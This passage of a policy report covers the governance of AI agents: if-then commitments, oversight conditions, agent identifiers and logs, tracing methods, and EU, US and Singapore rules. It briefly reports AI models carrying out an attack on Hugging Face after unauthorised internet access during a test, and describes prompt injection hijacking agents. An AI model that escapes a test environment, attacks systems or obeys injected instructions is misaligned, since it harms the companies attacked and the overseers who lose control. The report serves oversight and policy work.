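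A commitment of the form "if we observe this, we will do that" specifies a warning sign and the response to it in advance. It is useful to people who disagree about risk, because someone who thinks a failure is very unlikely loses little by agreeing to a response that would follow only if it happened. It also largely avoids Nordmann's objection, because it treats the warning sign as hypothetical until somebody observes it. The vendor still has to build the measuring tools and work out how to suspend payments in advance. A review date obliges somebody to check whether the commitment still makes sense.

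### A plan for the purchasing agent

The table applies these methods to an agent with 50,000 users. All of the thresholds are illustrative.

| Possible harm | Early indicator | Who measures it | Threshold | Response agreed in advance | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overpayments | Accounts with a payment above the supplier's quote and no recorded reason | Vendor, with an outside accountant checking a random sample | 0.1% of accounts in a week | Vendor suspends automatic payment for that type of order and tells the developer | After 6 months |
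| Payments to fraudsters | Payments to newly changed bank details that the real supplier never receives | Banks | Two firms in a week | Banks hold payments to changed accounts until someone phones the supplier | After 6 months |
| Shortages caused by agents ordering together | Agents' total orders for one product | Regulator, using totals from all vendors | Twice the usual weekly amount | Vendors limit each agent to its user's normal order for two weeks | After 1 year |
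| Firms unable to buy without the agent | Firms that can place an order by hand in a yearly drill | Trade association | Fewer than 80% | Suppliers keep a telephone order line open | After 2 years |

The fault described earlier makes agents overpay by $40 for 100 users a week, so it would exceed the first row's threshold of 50 accounts in the first week.

Suppose the vendor had instead chosen customer complaints as its indicator and agreed to investigate if it received one complaint per 1,000 users in a month, or 50 complaints from its 50,000 users. If one victim in 200 complains, the fault produces about two complaints a month. Even if it affected twenty times as many people, it would produce only about 43, and the vendor could keep its promise without investigating. Complaints are therefore a poor indicator of harms that people rarely notice.

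The better indicator can fail too. Suppliers sometimes add a delivery charge after giving a quote. If 0.3% of accounts have an innocent difference of this kind each week and nobody records the reason, the alarm goes off every week and staff learn to ignore it. The vendor has to measure the normal rate before it can choose a sensible threshold. Penalties also encourage evasion, since a vendor that faced a fine for too many complaints could make the complaint form harder to find.

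Every row begins with a harm that somebody thought of, and nobody would have written one for the flammable varnish that burned a tenant's belongings. One partial remedy is to have an accountant read the complete records of a few randomly chosen firms without being told what to look for. This costs more per firm than an automatic check, but it could find harms that aren't on the list.

The list depends on who helps to write it. The vendor, the developer and the banks would expect an invitation, but the tenant, a varnish supplier with three employees and the moderator of an old German website would not. The OECD warns against letting vocal vested interests dominate such consultations. An open invitation is not enough, because larger companies have staff whose job is to attend, while a small supplier loses a day's work. A regulator could pay small suppliers for their time or ask their trade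 association to represent them. The suppliers don't need to understand how a language model works to explain that a cancelled order for specially mixed varnish could ruin them.

### Setting the rules before the agent runs

The same approach can guide one person in charge of one agent. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while a review afterwards may come too late to prevent harm that builds up over many actions. They propose that the person set conditions for the agent's work before it starts, check what it did, and revise the conditions for the next round.

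Their example is an agent that handles a university research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines many meeting requests, each for a good reason. Most of the refusals go to students, because students tend to ask at short notice and the leader's calendar is already full of journalists and collaborators. The leader would never have accepted this pattern, but could not have seen it from any single refusal.

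The workshop's owner could write the four parts of Baum and colleagues' conditions as follows. The purpose is to keep three weeks' varnish in stock and to put reliability before price when they conflict. The limits allow only approved products and payments of up to €500. For cases the rules don't settle, the considerations include the owner's wish to keep a twenty-year relationship with one supplier. Under the escalation triggers, the agent must stop and ask if, for instance, a supplier changes its bank details or the long-standing supplier's share of the orders falls below 70% of what it was.

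That last trigger deals with gradual change. Suppose the agent moves 5% of the old supplier's remaining business to cheaper competitors each month. Every move saves money, but without the trigger the supplier would have only 54% of its former orders after a year. The trigger would stop the agent in the seventh month.

This is demanding work. A human buyer learns what matters to a firm by working there, and the owner can ask whether the buyer has understood. Baum and colleagues argue that neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so the owner has to put into words things that nobody has needed to say before. The owner must then check the records regularly for patterns. The software has to accept reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules, produce records short enough for a person to read, and apply changes quickly. Otherwise, the written conditions can become oversight theatre, in which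 paperwork gives the appearance of control without providing it.

The owner also takes on a duty to explain any harm that falls within their role, even if they did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish this duty from blame and from compensation. If the owner set sensible conditions and the software failed to follow them, the provider has to answer for the failure.

The method fails in some situations. In the university example, the agent may turn down unsolicited requests from the media. It should not do so when the journalist is an old collaborator, but Baum and colleagues doubt that a more detailed rule could have covered such a case. Inspection would reveal the mistake only after the agent had made it. That is acceptable when the loss is a €90 payment that the owner can learn from, but useless when the first mistake empties the account.

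Triggers can also fail if they rely on the model to recognise that something is unusual. A forged letter about new bank details looks like a genuine one. A trigger that fires at *any* change of bank details still works, because the software only has to compare two account numbers. The €500 limit is even more robust, because it caps the loss from a single payment whatever the reason for it. Such plain limits probably protect a small firm better than a long statement of its values, although they wouldn't help the old supplier.

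Baum and colleagues only consider a single person overseeing one or more agents. Their account doesn't cover agents that negotiate with each other or are overseen by an institution, so it leaves out the shortage that forty workshops' agents cause together. They also think that existing systems don't yet meet their technical requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do. That conclusion depends on their premise that effective oversight is impossible unless those requirements are met, and it would rule out much less if fixed limits were enough to make a particular use low-risk.

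### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The largest AI developers have made their own if-then commitments, mostly about dangers far greater than overpayment. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework, first published in December 2023, identifies areas of high risk and determines the safeguards a model needs before release.

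GPT-6 Astra was a test of this approach. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September with strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity.

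The commitment had some effect. OpenAI raised the alarm before it was certain, and it limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action. But if another company's software connects directly to the model, as a purchasing agent would, the task stops, so a false alarm about hacking could leave the workshop without varnish.

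It is harder to say how much of OpenAI's caution came from the threshold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed the urgency of its work on safeguards to the evidence about Astra, the attack on Hugging Face and rapid progress in its internal research. Fortune (2026) links the company's two-week pause in training to the attack. OpenAI also wrote the framework, ran the tests and decided that the new safeguards were sufficient. The release came only 27 days after the first warning, which might reflect months of earlier preparation or a low standard. Outsiders have little evidence to tell which.

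Fortune also reports that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model carried it out, and OpenAI had classified neither as Critical. The threshold measures a model's capabilities, but the attack also depended on how the models behaved and how well OpenAI had isolated its tests. A more useful indicator would have been any unauthorised internet access by an agent during a test, with an agreement to stop the test until somebody understood the cause. OpenAI's staff saw such access around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. This indicator is easy to choose in hindsight and might have stopped many harmless tests, but it takes little effort to measure.

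Anthropic changed its commitment before a comparable test could occur. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful may end up in the lead. But companies are most tempted to neglect safety when the race is close, which is when the promise no longer applies. OpenAI had made a related exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

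A company that sets its own threshold can change it before it is reached. The bookkeeping vendor, for example, could raise its limit for overpayments from 0.1% of accounts to 1% in a bad month. This would be harder if the limit were written into its contracts with customers, or if someone else were responsible for the response. If banks have agreed to hold payments to changed accounts after two frauds in a week, the vendor can't cancel that agreement by editing its own policy.

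## What technical systems around agents would have to be in place first?

A bank that agrees to hold agents' payments to changed accounts has to know which payments come from agents. A supplier that receives a strange order needs somebody to phone. Both depend on agent infrastructure, the systems outside agents that identify them, shape their dealings with others and help to undo harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares this with road safety, where training improves individual drivers but traffic lights and speed cameras affect everyone on the road. A developer can train its own agent to follow instructions better, but a way to cancel orders also helps with agents whose developers took less care.

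The idea developed over about two years. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, mostly advised the companies that build and deploy agents. Its suggestions included ruling out some actions, requiring a person's approval for others, and giving users a record of what the agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, assessed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways for outsiders to learn where agents are used and by whom. Chan also led the 2025 work on infrastructure, which catalogues research directions but does not test them.

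### Attributing actions

Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that the law recognises. Someone checks the workshop's identity, for instance against the official company register, and attaches the result to the agent or its orders. The name need not be public. An intermediary could hold it and tell the supplier only that a real company is behind the order, much as a licence plate lets the police find a car's owner without showing the name to other drivers. Logins already provide part of this link. A bank knows whose account an agent is using, but many websites have only a pseudonym, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system. Binding doesn't settle who is liable for a bad order, and a leak would expose the names.

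An agent identifier is a unique label for one running copy of an agent, which has its own user, tools and history. The product's name would be too broad, because 50,000 firms may use the same purchasing agent and only one copy ordered the varnish. A login token is too narrow, because it works on one website and can't link an agent's behaviour at several suppliers. An internet address is unreliable, because many users may share it.

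Anyone could copy a plain label, so the identifier needs a cryptographic signature. The vendor keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software signs each order with the secret key, and the supplier's software uses the public key to check that the order came from the vendor's system and that nobody altered it on the way. Anyone who steals the secret key can still impersonate the agent. Identifiers may also help attackers pick out the agents that handle the most money.

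Certification adds claims about the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use, how much it may spend without approval, or whether an auditor has tested it against forged invoices. Web browsers warn people about sites without a valid security certificate. Suppliers could similarly refuse uncertified agents, which would give vendors a reason to have their agents tested. But nobody can certify that an agent will never break a rule, and a true claim can become outdated when the agent gets a new tool.

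The certifier may also be careless, and a lax certifier is most attractive to firms that would fail a strict one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites and often skipped the checks it claimed to make. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without one.

### Shaping interactions

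An agent channel is a separate entrance for agents to a website or payment service. The varnish supplier could offer agents a plain order form with fixed fields, which would leave fewer places to hide a prompt injection than an ordinary web page. If a malicious program started to spread among agents, the supplier could close that entrance and keep taking orders from people. The channel only helps with agents that use it, and vendors would choose it if it were faster and more reliable than the human website. That incentive will weaken as agents get better at using human websites, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that building channels may be urgent.

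Commitment devices make promises enforceable. With escrow, for example, a third party holds the workshop's money until the varnish arrives. An assurance contract takes effect only if enough people join, as with pledges on the fundraising site Kickstarter. The forty workshops whose agents caused a shortage by doubling their orders could have used such a contract. Each agent would have promised to buy its normal amount if the others did too.

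Software can enforce some promises automatically. A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that pays when its conditions are met, but it needs reliable information about those conditions. It can confirm that a payment arrived, but not that delivered varnish is the right colour. Enforceable promises can also do damage, because an agent that has misunderstood its user may commit the user's money to something unwanted, and sellers' agents could use such promises to keep prices high.

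### Detecting and remedying harm

Investigators need records to reconstruct what an agent did. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper funded by Microsoft, recommends recording where an agent came from, what it was authorised to do and the conditions in which it ran. For the purchasing agent, this means logging each action, the versions of its model and tools, the owner's instructions and limits on that day, and the e-mails and web pages it received. If it passed work to another agent, the log should also show what authority it passed on. The vendor has to store the log so that later changes are detectable, and protect it because it contains the workshop's letters and bank details.

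Incident reporting needs somebody to filter out false reports, look for patterns in the rest and respond. Several civil society groups already collect reports about AI, but no government or company has committed to acting on them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes that agents file reports too. A supplier's order-handling agent might report receiving a dozen orders in one week that were each ten times the customer's usual size. Such reports would be especially useful for detecting problems with agents that people run on their own computers, where no vendor can monitor them. But automatic reporting also makes it easy to submit thousands of plausible false reports, perhaps to distract a regulator from a real one. Requiring reporters to prove their identity would reduce the number of false reports, but it would also discourage some honest people who fear reprisals.

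Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, as it does in aviation. It also keeps customers from learning which vendor's product had the fault. A reporting body could publish the fault and the remedy without the vendor's name, and leave punishment to a separate authority.

Rollback means cancelling or undoing an action. Banks already reverse fraudulent card payments, and software can restore a deleted file from a saved copy. For orders, the supplier has to agree beforehand to a cancellation period. Suppliers may resist, because they can't plan their stock if buyers keep cancelling. Easy reversal can also make vendors and users careless, since someone else bears part of the cost. A supplier could discourage this by charging €50 per cancellation. Some harms can't be undone, such as a fire or a customer reading a confidential letter.

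Rollback is useful even if only one supplier offers it, but an identifier is useless until other companies' software can read it. A small vendor with little money might therefore start with the cancellation period.

### One wrong order, with and without these systems

Suppose the purchasing agent needs 40 litres of a specially mixed varnish at €12 a litre, which the supplier sells in ten-litre tins. After an update, the vendor's ordering tool no longer shows the model which unit a form uses, so the agent enters "40" in a box that counts tins and orders 400 litres for €4,800 instead of 40 litres for €480. The workshop's €500 approval limit doesn't stop the order because it covers only payments, and this supplier bills at the end of the month.

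Without agent infrastructure, the order that arrives on Monday looks like any other web order. An employee at the supplier finds the amount odd and emails the workshop. The agent, which reads the workshop's mail, checks the question against its own order and confirms 40 tins. The supplier mixes the varnish on Wednesday, and the owner learns of the order from the delivery driver on Friday. The supplier refuses to take back a special colour. The vendor's help desk attributes the complaint to customer error. Eleven other firms have the same problem that month, and each argues with its own supplier.

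With the systems in place, Monday's order carries a signed identifier. The supplier's software confirms that the order came from the vendor's purchasing agent, acting for a verified company, and shows the phone number of a person there. The employee calls the owner, who cancels in time because the supplier waits 24 hours before mixing anything an agent has ordered. The supplier files a report with the identifier and the order number. The vendor checks the log and finds the missing unit. It then searches for other orders that the same version of the tool sent to forms that count tins, finds the eleven other firms, warns them and withdraws the update.

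| Step | What somebody must have recorded beforehand | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier identifies the agent | The agent's identifier and the vendor's public key | Vendor, in a register that suppliers' software can read |
| The supplier reaches the workshop | The workshop's verified identity and a contact other than the agent | Vendor or an independent intermediary |
| The supplier reverses the order | The order, its time of arrival and the cancellation terms | Supplier |
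| The vendor finds the other firms | Tool version, form and quantity for every order | Vendor |

The last step covers only one vendor's customers. If ten vendors use the same ordering tool, the report has to reach all of them, and their logs have to describe tools and quantities the same way for the searches to work.

The rescue also began with an employee who thought 400 litres was odd. Nobody would have questioned one extra tin. An identifier shows who sent an order, but not whether the order is right. A certificate listing €500 as the largest order the agent could place alone would have let the supplier's software reject the €4,800 order without a person having to spot the mistake.

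### What was working in 2026

Identity systems are the most advanced of these. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) dates Microsoft's announcement of Entra Agent ID, its identity service for agents, to May 2025, and the general release of its related product Agent 365 to May 2026. Palo Alto Networks launched a rival, Idira, the same month. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Idira keeps an inventory of a company's agents, gives each one credentials for a single task and withdraws them when the task ends. Stolen credentials would therefore be usable only briefly. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can check that they come from it.

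Payment systems for agents are developing too. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. It uses signed "mandates" that record what a user has authorised an agent to buy, so the seller and the bank have evidence if the user later disputes the purchase. A mandate would have stopped the order for 40 tins if it had included a price limit, but not if it had only listed varnish as the product.

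Many companies don't yet use the agent identity products already on sale. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures that about 22% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while about 46% run them on shared keys. If the workshop's agent and its bookkeeper used the same key, no one could tell from the records which of them had placed an order.

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found that no single standard covers an agent from registration to retirement. The biggest gap appears when agents delegate work. The purchasing agent might delegate price comparison to a second agent, which might delegate delivery arrangements to a third. Each handover should narrow the permissions, so that the delivery agent can't make payments. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, handles one handover well. But no standard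 in use lets the supplier check a whole chain of handovers, and competing products issue credentials in incompatible formats.

The review concludes that engineering alone will not close such gaps. That is persuasive for predicting behaviour, because a model can respond differently to the same input even when its identity is well proven. It is less persuasive for chains of agents, for which researchers have already proposed extensions to OAuth. The larger obstacle there may be getting companies to agree on one.

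The international experts whom Singapore convened in May 2026 found the strongest convergence on attribution, and judged the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour less mature. Most monitoring still happens within individual companies' systems. A fault that affects several vendors' customers may therefore go unnoticed for months, even if a supplier can identify an agent within seconds.

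### Tracing an agent without an identifier

Hugging Face had records of the attack on it and OpenAI had records of its test, but neither set was enough to connect the two. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes a way to trace agents that carry no identifier. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference code in a reply to its message. The agent's software passes the text to the model, so the code appears in the logs of the company that hosts the model, next to the agent's customer account. The investigator gives that company the code and the approximate time, and the company searches the sessions active then. The varnish supplier could put such a code in its order confirmation.

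When the agent's operator did not try to hide, the search found every code placed in a conversation. But ordinary software can lose a code, for instance by summarising a web page before the model receives it, so Chocron and colleagues also tested markers made of five broader traits, such as the tone of a message or the layout of a page. A session counted as a match if it contained at least three of the five traits in conversations, or at least four on web pages and in hacking exercises.

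| Test | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The false matches matter because a large AI company serves many customers at once. If 2,000 conversations were under way, about 30 would match falsely. With 2,000 sessions reading web pages, about 212 would. Requiring all five traits on web pages cuts the false match rate to 2.0%, but the search then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages. The search gives an investigator a list of leads, and Chocron and colleagues want the hosting company to review any match before acting on it. They would also restrict searches to authorised parties and log each request.

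These were laboratory tests with computer-generated conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking challenges. In practice, the investigator must guess where the agent will read next, which is hard if it has already moved on. The hosting company must also have kept its logs and be willing to search them. The method can't trace an agent if the operator runs the model on their own computers.

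### Who would build and pay for it?

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan argues that private companies have good reasons to provide most of this infrastructure. Customers prefer agents they can control, so vendors will offer spending limits, previews and undo buttons. Agents also sell better if they can interact with websites and with one another. Website operators want to keep out spam but admit paying customers, so they have reason to demand identification.

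Even where these incentives are strong, a vendor that earns a fee on each purchase might set the default spending limit too high or make the undo button hard to find. The incentives are weakest for harms that spread beyond the customer. In Chan's example, many businesses manage their stock with agents from one AI company, and a single prompt injection on a supplier's website could hijack all of those agents. Companies could reduce this risk by pooling anonymous data on agents' behaviour and agreeing on "circuit breakers" that restrict agents in an emergency. But few buyers would choose an agent because its vendor had paid for either, and competitors are reluctant to share data.

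The overpayment fault described earlier shows why shared monitoring is hard to fund. The fault costs 50,000 users a combined $4,000 a week, or $208,000 a year if nobody finds it. Suppose a shared monitoring service would cost $60,000 a year and find the fault after two weeks, saving users $200,000. If ten vendors have 5,000 customers each, one vendor's customers would save only $20,000, so no vendor would pay for the service alone. Splitting the bill would cost each vendor $6,000, but a vendor that refused to pay would still benefit when the developer corrected the shared model. Customers, who never noticed the loss, would not reward the vendors that paid. A compulsory fee of $1.20 per user per year would cover the whole cost.

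Finance had a similar problem and mostly solved it after crises. American regulators standardised trading pauses after the 1987 crash and ordered a shared record of trades after the flash crash of 2010. The US also created a council to watch for risks across its financial system after the 2008 crisis.

Chan nevertheless sees only one gap that clearly needs government action. If a business wants its agent to present an official ID, the government has to let other people's software verify it. For other infrastructure, he recommends that public agencies monitor how well private systems work, and that governments intervene only if those systems fail, by bringing companies together, regulating or building something themselves. He points out that officials may lack the skill to build such systems, and that users may avoid state-run ones for fear of surveillance. Private companies also led the move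 to encrypted websites.

That division of labour makes sense for spending limits and undo buttons, which a consumer agency can test by buying the product. It works less well for faults spread across vendors. Testing new releases would probably miss an error that affects 0.2% of users a week, and without pooled data an agency would have little evidence that private monitoring had failed. Of these systems, pooled monitoring therefore has the best case for public funding or a compulsory fee before anyone has shown that the market won't supply it.

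### Privacy, exclusion and control

A log detailed enough to explain a wrong order also shows what a firm buys, from whom and at what price. A log from a private person's agent might include medical appointments or donations. Leaving logs with the vendor and releasing only the entries about a particular incident would limit the exposure. Giving each supplier a different identifier for the same agent would keep suppliers from combining their records to track a customer. But then they can't tell that one faulty agent has harmed several of them, unless an intermediary can match the identifiers.

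*Infrastructure for AI Agents* accepts that identity binding will not suit every use, partly because it could deter whistleblowers. Whether it is required could depend on what the agent does. For example, an agent that spends money would have to be linked to a verified company or person, while one that only reads public web pages would not.

Small developers could lose access to the market. If suppliers accepted only agents certified by a few large platforms, a workshop that had built its own agent would have to go back to ordering by hand. Free, open technical standards would help, as would fees that rise with the number of users. Bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's standards, could host the work on these new ones.

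Whoever runs a widely used register gains power over everyone who needs to be on it. An operator that also sells agents could give its own agents a faster channel or refuse to recognise competitors' identifiers. Chan has found no evidence of this so far but thinks it is worth watching for. Abuse would be harder if there were several registers that accepted each other's entries and a vendor could move its agents and their records between them.

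Early mistakes in shared systems can also last for decades. The internet directs traffic using a protocol that, in its basic form, doesn't check whether the routes networks announce are correct. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. A version that can verify routes exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because each gains little until others do the same. Agent infrastructure could have the same problem, so its designers need a way to replace weak parts before everyone depends on them.

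Some operators will never register their agents, either because they are criminals or because they didn't bother. Suppliers could still limit the damage by asking unknown buyers to pay in advance or by delaying large orders. But agents are hard to identify, because tests that ask visitors to prove they are human have become unreliable and some agents present themselves as ordinary browsers. A supplier that refused every order without an identifier would also turn away the workshop's owner if the agent broke down and the owner had to order by hand.

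## What have governments put in place, and does it act before harm?

Suppliers can refuse orders from agents that carry no identifier, but only governments can make testing, logging or registration compulsory for everyone. By early December 2026, most official documents written specifically for agents were voluntary, and most binding rules applied to the few companies that develop the largest AI models. The table compares six of the main instruments.

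| Instrument | Names agents? | Who must comply | Before release | Must report | Who can act against a system | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most advanced models | No, but its definitions cover them | Model developers | Test the model, assess and reduce major risks | Serious incidents | European Commission, which can have a model withdrawn | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
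| EU rules for high-risk systems | No, but its definitions cover them | Mainly vendors, with lighter duties for users | Manage risks, test, document, provide for human oversight | Serious incidents | Mostly national authorities | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Yes | Nobody | Limit the agent's powers, test it, set approval points (advice) | Nothing | Nobody | Published January 2026 |
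| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Yes | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody | Began February 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No | Developers of the largest models | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | Critical safety incidents | Attorney general, who can seek fines | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Developers of the largest models | Publish a safety plan | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Attorney general, who can seek fines | From January 2027 |

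### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to decide whether a task suits an agent, limit the tools and data the agent can reach, and make particular people answerable for it. It also advises them to decide which actions need a person's approval, test the agent before release, monitor it afterwards and explain its limits to users. For the purchasing agent, this advice would cover the €500 approval limit and a test against forged invoices. Of the instruments in the table, the framework comes closest to what a small firm's agent needs. But vendors can ignore it without penalty, so those that follow it will probably be the ones that were already careful.

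In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which does not regulate. CAISI's acting director, Austin Mayron, said the first steps were asking companies about security problems with agents and publishing a NIST paper on AI identity and verification for comment, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). CAISI also planned meetings about barriers to adoption in health care, education and finance.

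These are questions and drafts, and their stated purpose is to help businesses adopt agents. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when its focus shifted from safety towards standards and innovation, according to Mayron. Voluntary standards can still prevent harm, for example by giving agents' identifiers a common format. Some companies are acting before the standards are finished. At the same event, Mastercard's privacy chief listed four precautions for agents that make payments: check that the agent is legitimate, protect its payment credentials, make sure the customer authorised the purchase, and keep records for disputes.

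China's government published implementation opinions on AI agents on 8 May 2026. In China, "opinions" are policy documents that guide officials, and duties with penalties usually come from separate laws and regulations. One such regulation, from 2023, requires a security assessment before the launch of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A chatbot for the general public could easily fall under it, but a tool for buying varnish probably would not.

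### How the EU's AI Act covers agents

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, before businesses used agents widely. It also applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act doesn't need one, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, and the Act has rules for both. The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is still preliminary.

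The strictest model rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which match the most advanced models in ability and could cause significant harm across the EU. A model's autonomy and use of tools can help to put it in this class. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce major risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains how a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. A developer that follows the code is presumed to comply with the law. Under the code, it must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also test the model in combination with tools, and hold back the release if the risks are unacceptable.

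This is governance before harm, but only for large-scale harm. The developer of the purchasing agent's model would have to check whether the model could escape human control, but not whether an agent built on it overpays for varnish.

The requirements for an AI system depend mainly on what it is for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls into one of eight areas, including hiring, education and the administration of justice. AAIF, an industry foundation for agents, points out that a powerful model does not by itself make an agent high-risk. An agent that summarises documents may be subject to few requirements until somebody connects it to hiring records and has it rank the applicants.

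Vendors might try to avoid the high-risk category by declaring that their agents are not for high-risk uses. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would make this harder. They would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A vendor that advertised an office agent as good at sorting job applications could not avoid the category by forbidding its use for hiring in the terms of service.

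The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were not ready, which was a practical reason to wait. But the delay means an agent can screen job applicants for another year without the risk management, records and human oversight that the Act will require.

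Other rules already apply. The Act bans harmful manipulation, and since August 2026 agents that deal directly with people have generally had to disclose that they are AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other EU laws that agent providers may have to comply with, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and online services. For an agent that reads a firm's letters, data protection law probably matters more day to day than the AI Act.

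### Five gaps and how far the Act can stretch

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice on performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. Their longer study with Kolt focuses on high-risk agents that run on the most advanced models. To see what the gaps would mean, suppose the bookkeeping vendor adds a feature that screens job applicants for its customers.

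The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy is easy to measure when there is a right answer, but nobody can say which of forty applicants is the correct choice. Robustness is a more suitable requirement for agents, but the Act describes it mainly in terms of technical faults and backup systems. Anthropic's experiment with an agent that ran an office vending machine shows why this may be too narrow. The agent could find suppliers and manage stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's own offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Backup systems would not have prevented these mistakes. However, the Act also calls for resilience to errors that arise from a system's interaction with people or other systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues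 accept that regulators could read this broadly.

An applicant could misuse the agent through prompt injection, by hiding text in a CV that tells it to rank them first. The Act's list of attacks doesn't name prompt injection, but it includes inputs designed to make a model err, and the same article requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses. Gardhouse and Oueslati's objection to the omission therefore seems overstated. Their stronger objection is that only model developers have detailed duties to prevent misuse, while the vendor, which chooses the agent's tools and permissions, faces general cybersecurity requirements.

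The Act's privacy safeguards depend on the vendor checking a set of data before release, but an agent keeps collecting information as it works. If the screening agent can read the workshop's mailbox, it might find an old letter in which an applicant mentioned an illness, and use the illness when ranking applicants. Data protection law already restricts such reuse, but nobody is well placed to notice it. The developer can't see the mailbox, the vendor did its checks before release, and the workshop may not know what the agent has read.

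Equity covers both who can afford good agents and how fairly agents treat people. The Act addresses access mainly through non-binding provisions. For fairness, it requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights before use, but it exempts private employers, so the workshop could screen applicants without an assessment. Gardhouse and Oueslati also want continuous monitoring instead of occasional assessments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a draft template that the Commission published in November for the required assessments. Users must update their assessment if relevant facts change while the system is in use, which partly addresses Gardhouse and Oueslati's objection but depends on someone noticing the change.

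The Act requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, but stopping it can't recall forty rejection letters it has already sent. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when controlling an agent depends more on software that records its actions and detects unusual ones. The experiments on approval described earlier support their argument. The Act does separately require high-risk systems to record events automatically, so it mainly lacks a duty to check those records for unusual patterns.

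The Commission's view that existing definitions are enough has academic support. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) classify agents as AI systems, which requires no new category of AI. On their reading, the model's developer must follow the model rules and give the vendor the information it needs, and the vendor must follow the high-risk rules. Hacker and Holweg still want more oversight of the software that coordinates several agents, a "traffic light" scheme that ties an agent's freedom to act to the risk of the task, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

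The two sides' positions are therefore close. Gardhouse and Oueslati mainly propose technical standards and guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for AI models. Guidance could explain what accuracy means for a screening agent, or how a developer should test for loss of control, but it could not extend the rights assessment to private employers, because the Act itself limits who must carry one out.

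### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

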